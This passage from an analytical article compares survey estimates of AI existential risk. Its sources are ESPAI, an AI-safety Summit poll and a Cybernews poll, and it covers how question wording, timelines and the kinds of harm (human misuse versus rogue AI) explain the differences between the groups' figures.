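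The discussion did clarify where the groups disagreed. Their estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, so the sceptics were not confident that advanced AI would turn out well, though they doubted that it would cause an existential catastrophe this century. The study changed the period and the list of harms together, so it is unclear which change did more to bring the estimates closer.

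In 2023, AI researchers' mean answer to the hundred-year wording of the question was less than two percentage points below their mean answer to the general wording. The difference would have been much larger if many of them thought like the institute's sceptics, who expect little danger this century and a lot afterwards. Researchers who see a sizeable risk seem to expect it, as the risk community does, within the lifetimes of people already born.

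### Similar numbers, different reasons

Two people who both answer 30% may have different outcomes in mind. The Summit's organisers asked attendees which dangers should get more of the community's resources. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by establishing a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on the danger of AI systems seizing control. Almost all of that lean came from attendees who expected AGI after 2032. The question was also about additional effort, so someone who considers rogue AI the greatest danger could still think it already gets enough.

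The field ranks human misuse above rogue AI more clearly. In the 2024 ESPAI, according to Portfolio, between 69% and 72% of respondents had substantial or extreme concerns about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations, and about growing inequality, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In the Cybernews poll, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2% named economic and political effects. Both ranked above AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

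A researcher worried about authoritarian governments might count a permanent dictatorship as disempowerment "of the human species", or might exclude it because the dictators are human. ESPAI does not record which interpretation respondents used, so a researcher's 30% and a Summit attendee's 30% could reflect the same causes or entirely different ones.

Expectations about timing differ too. The combined estimate of ESPAI's 2024 respondents gives HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2042, nine years after the Summit's median for AGI. But HLMI requires machines to be better than humans at every task, while the Summit's definition of AGI covers only 90% of roles. ESPAI also asked when every occupation could be automated, and the answer was 2098. The gap in dates, like the gap in risk, is therefore sensitive to wording.

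Shorter timelines do not clearly account for the community's higher estimates. Summit attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, with a correlation of −0.25 between the expected year of AGI and the estimated risk. That correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates, and with 59 people it is barely distinguishable from chance.

AI researchers with high estimates also agree less about what to do than the risk community might hope. In 2024, 9% of ESPAI respondents said that "much slower" progress would make them most optimistic about the future, up from 5% in 2023. Even if all of them had put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more, they would be only about a third of the researchers who gave estimates that high.
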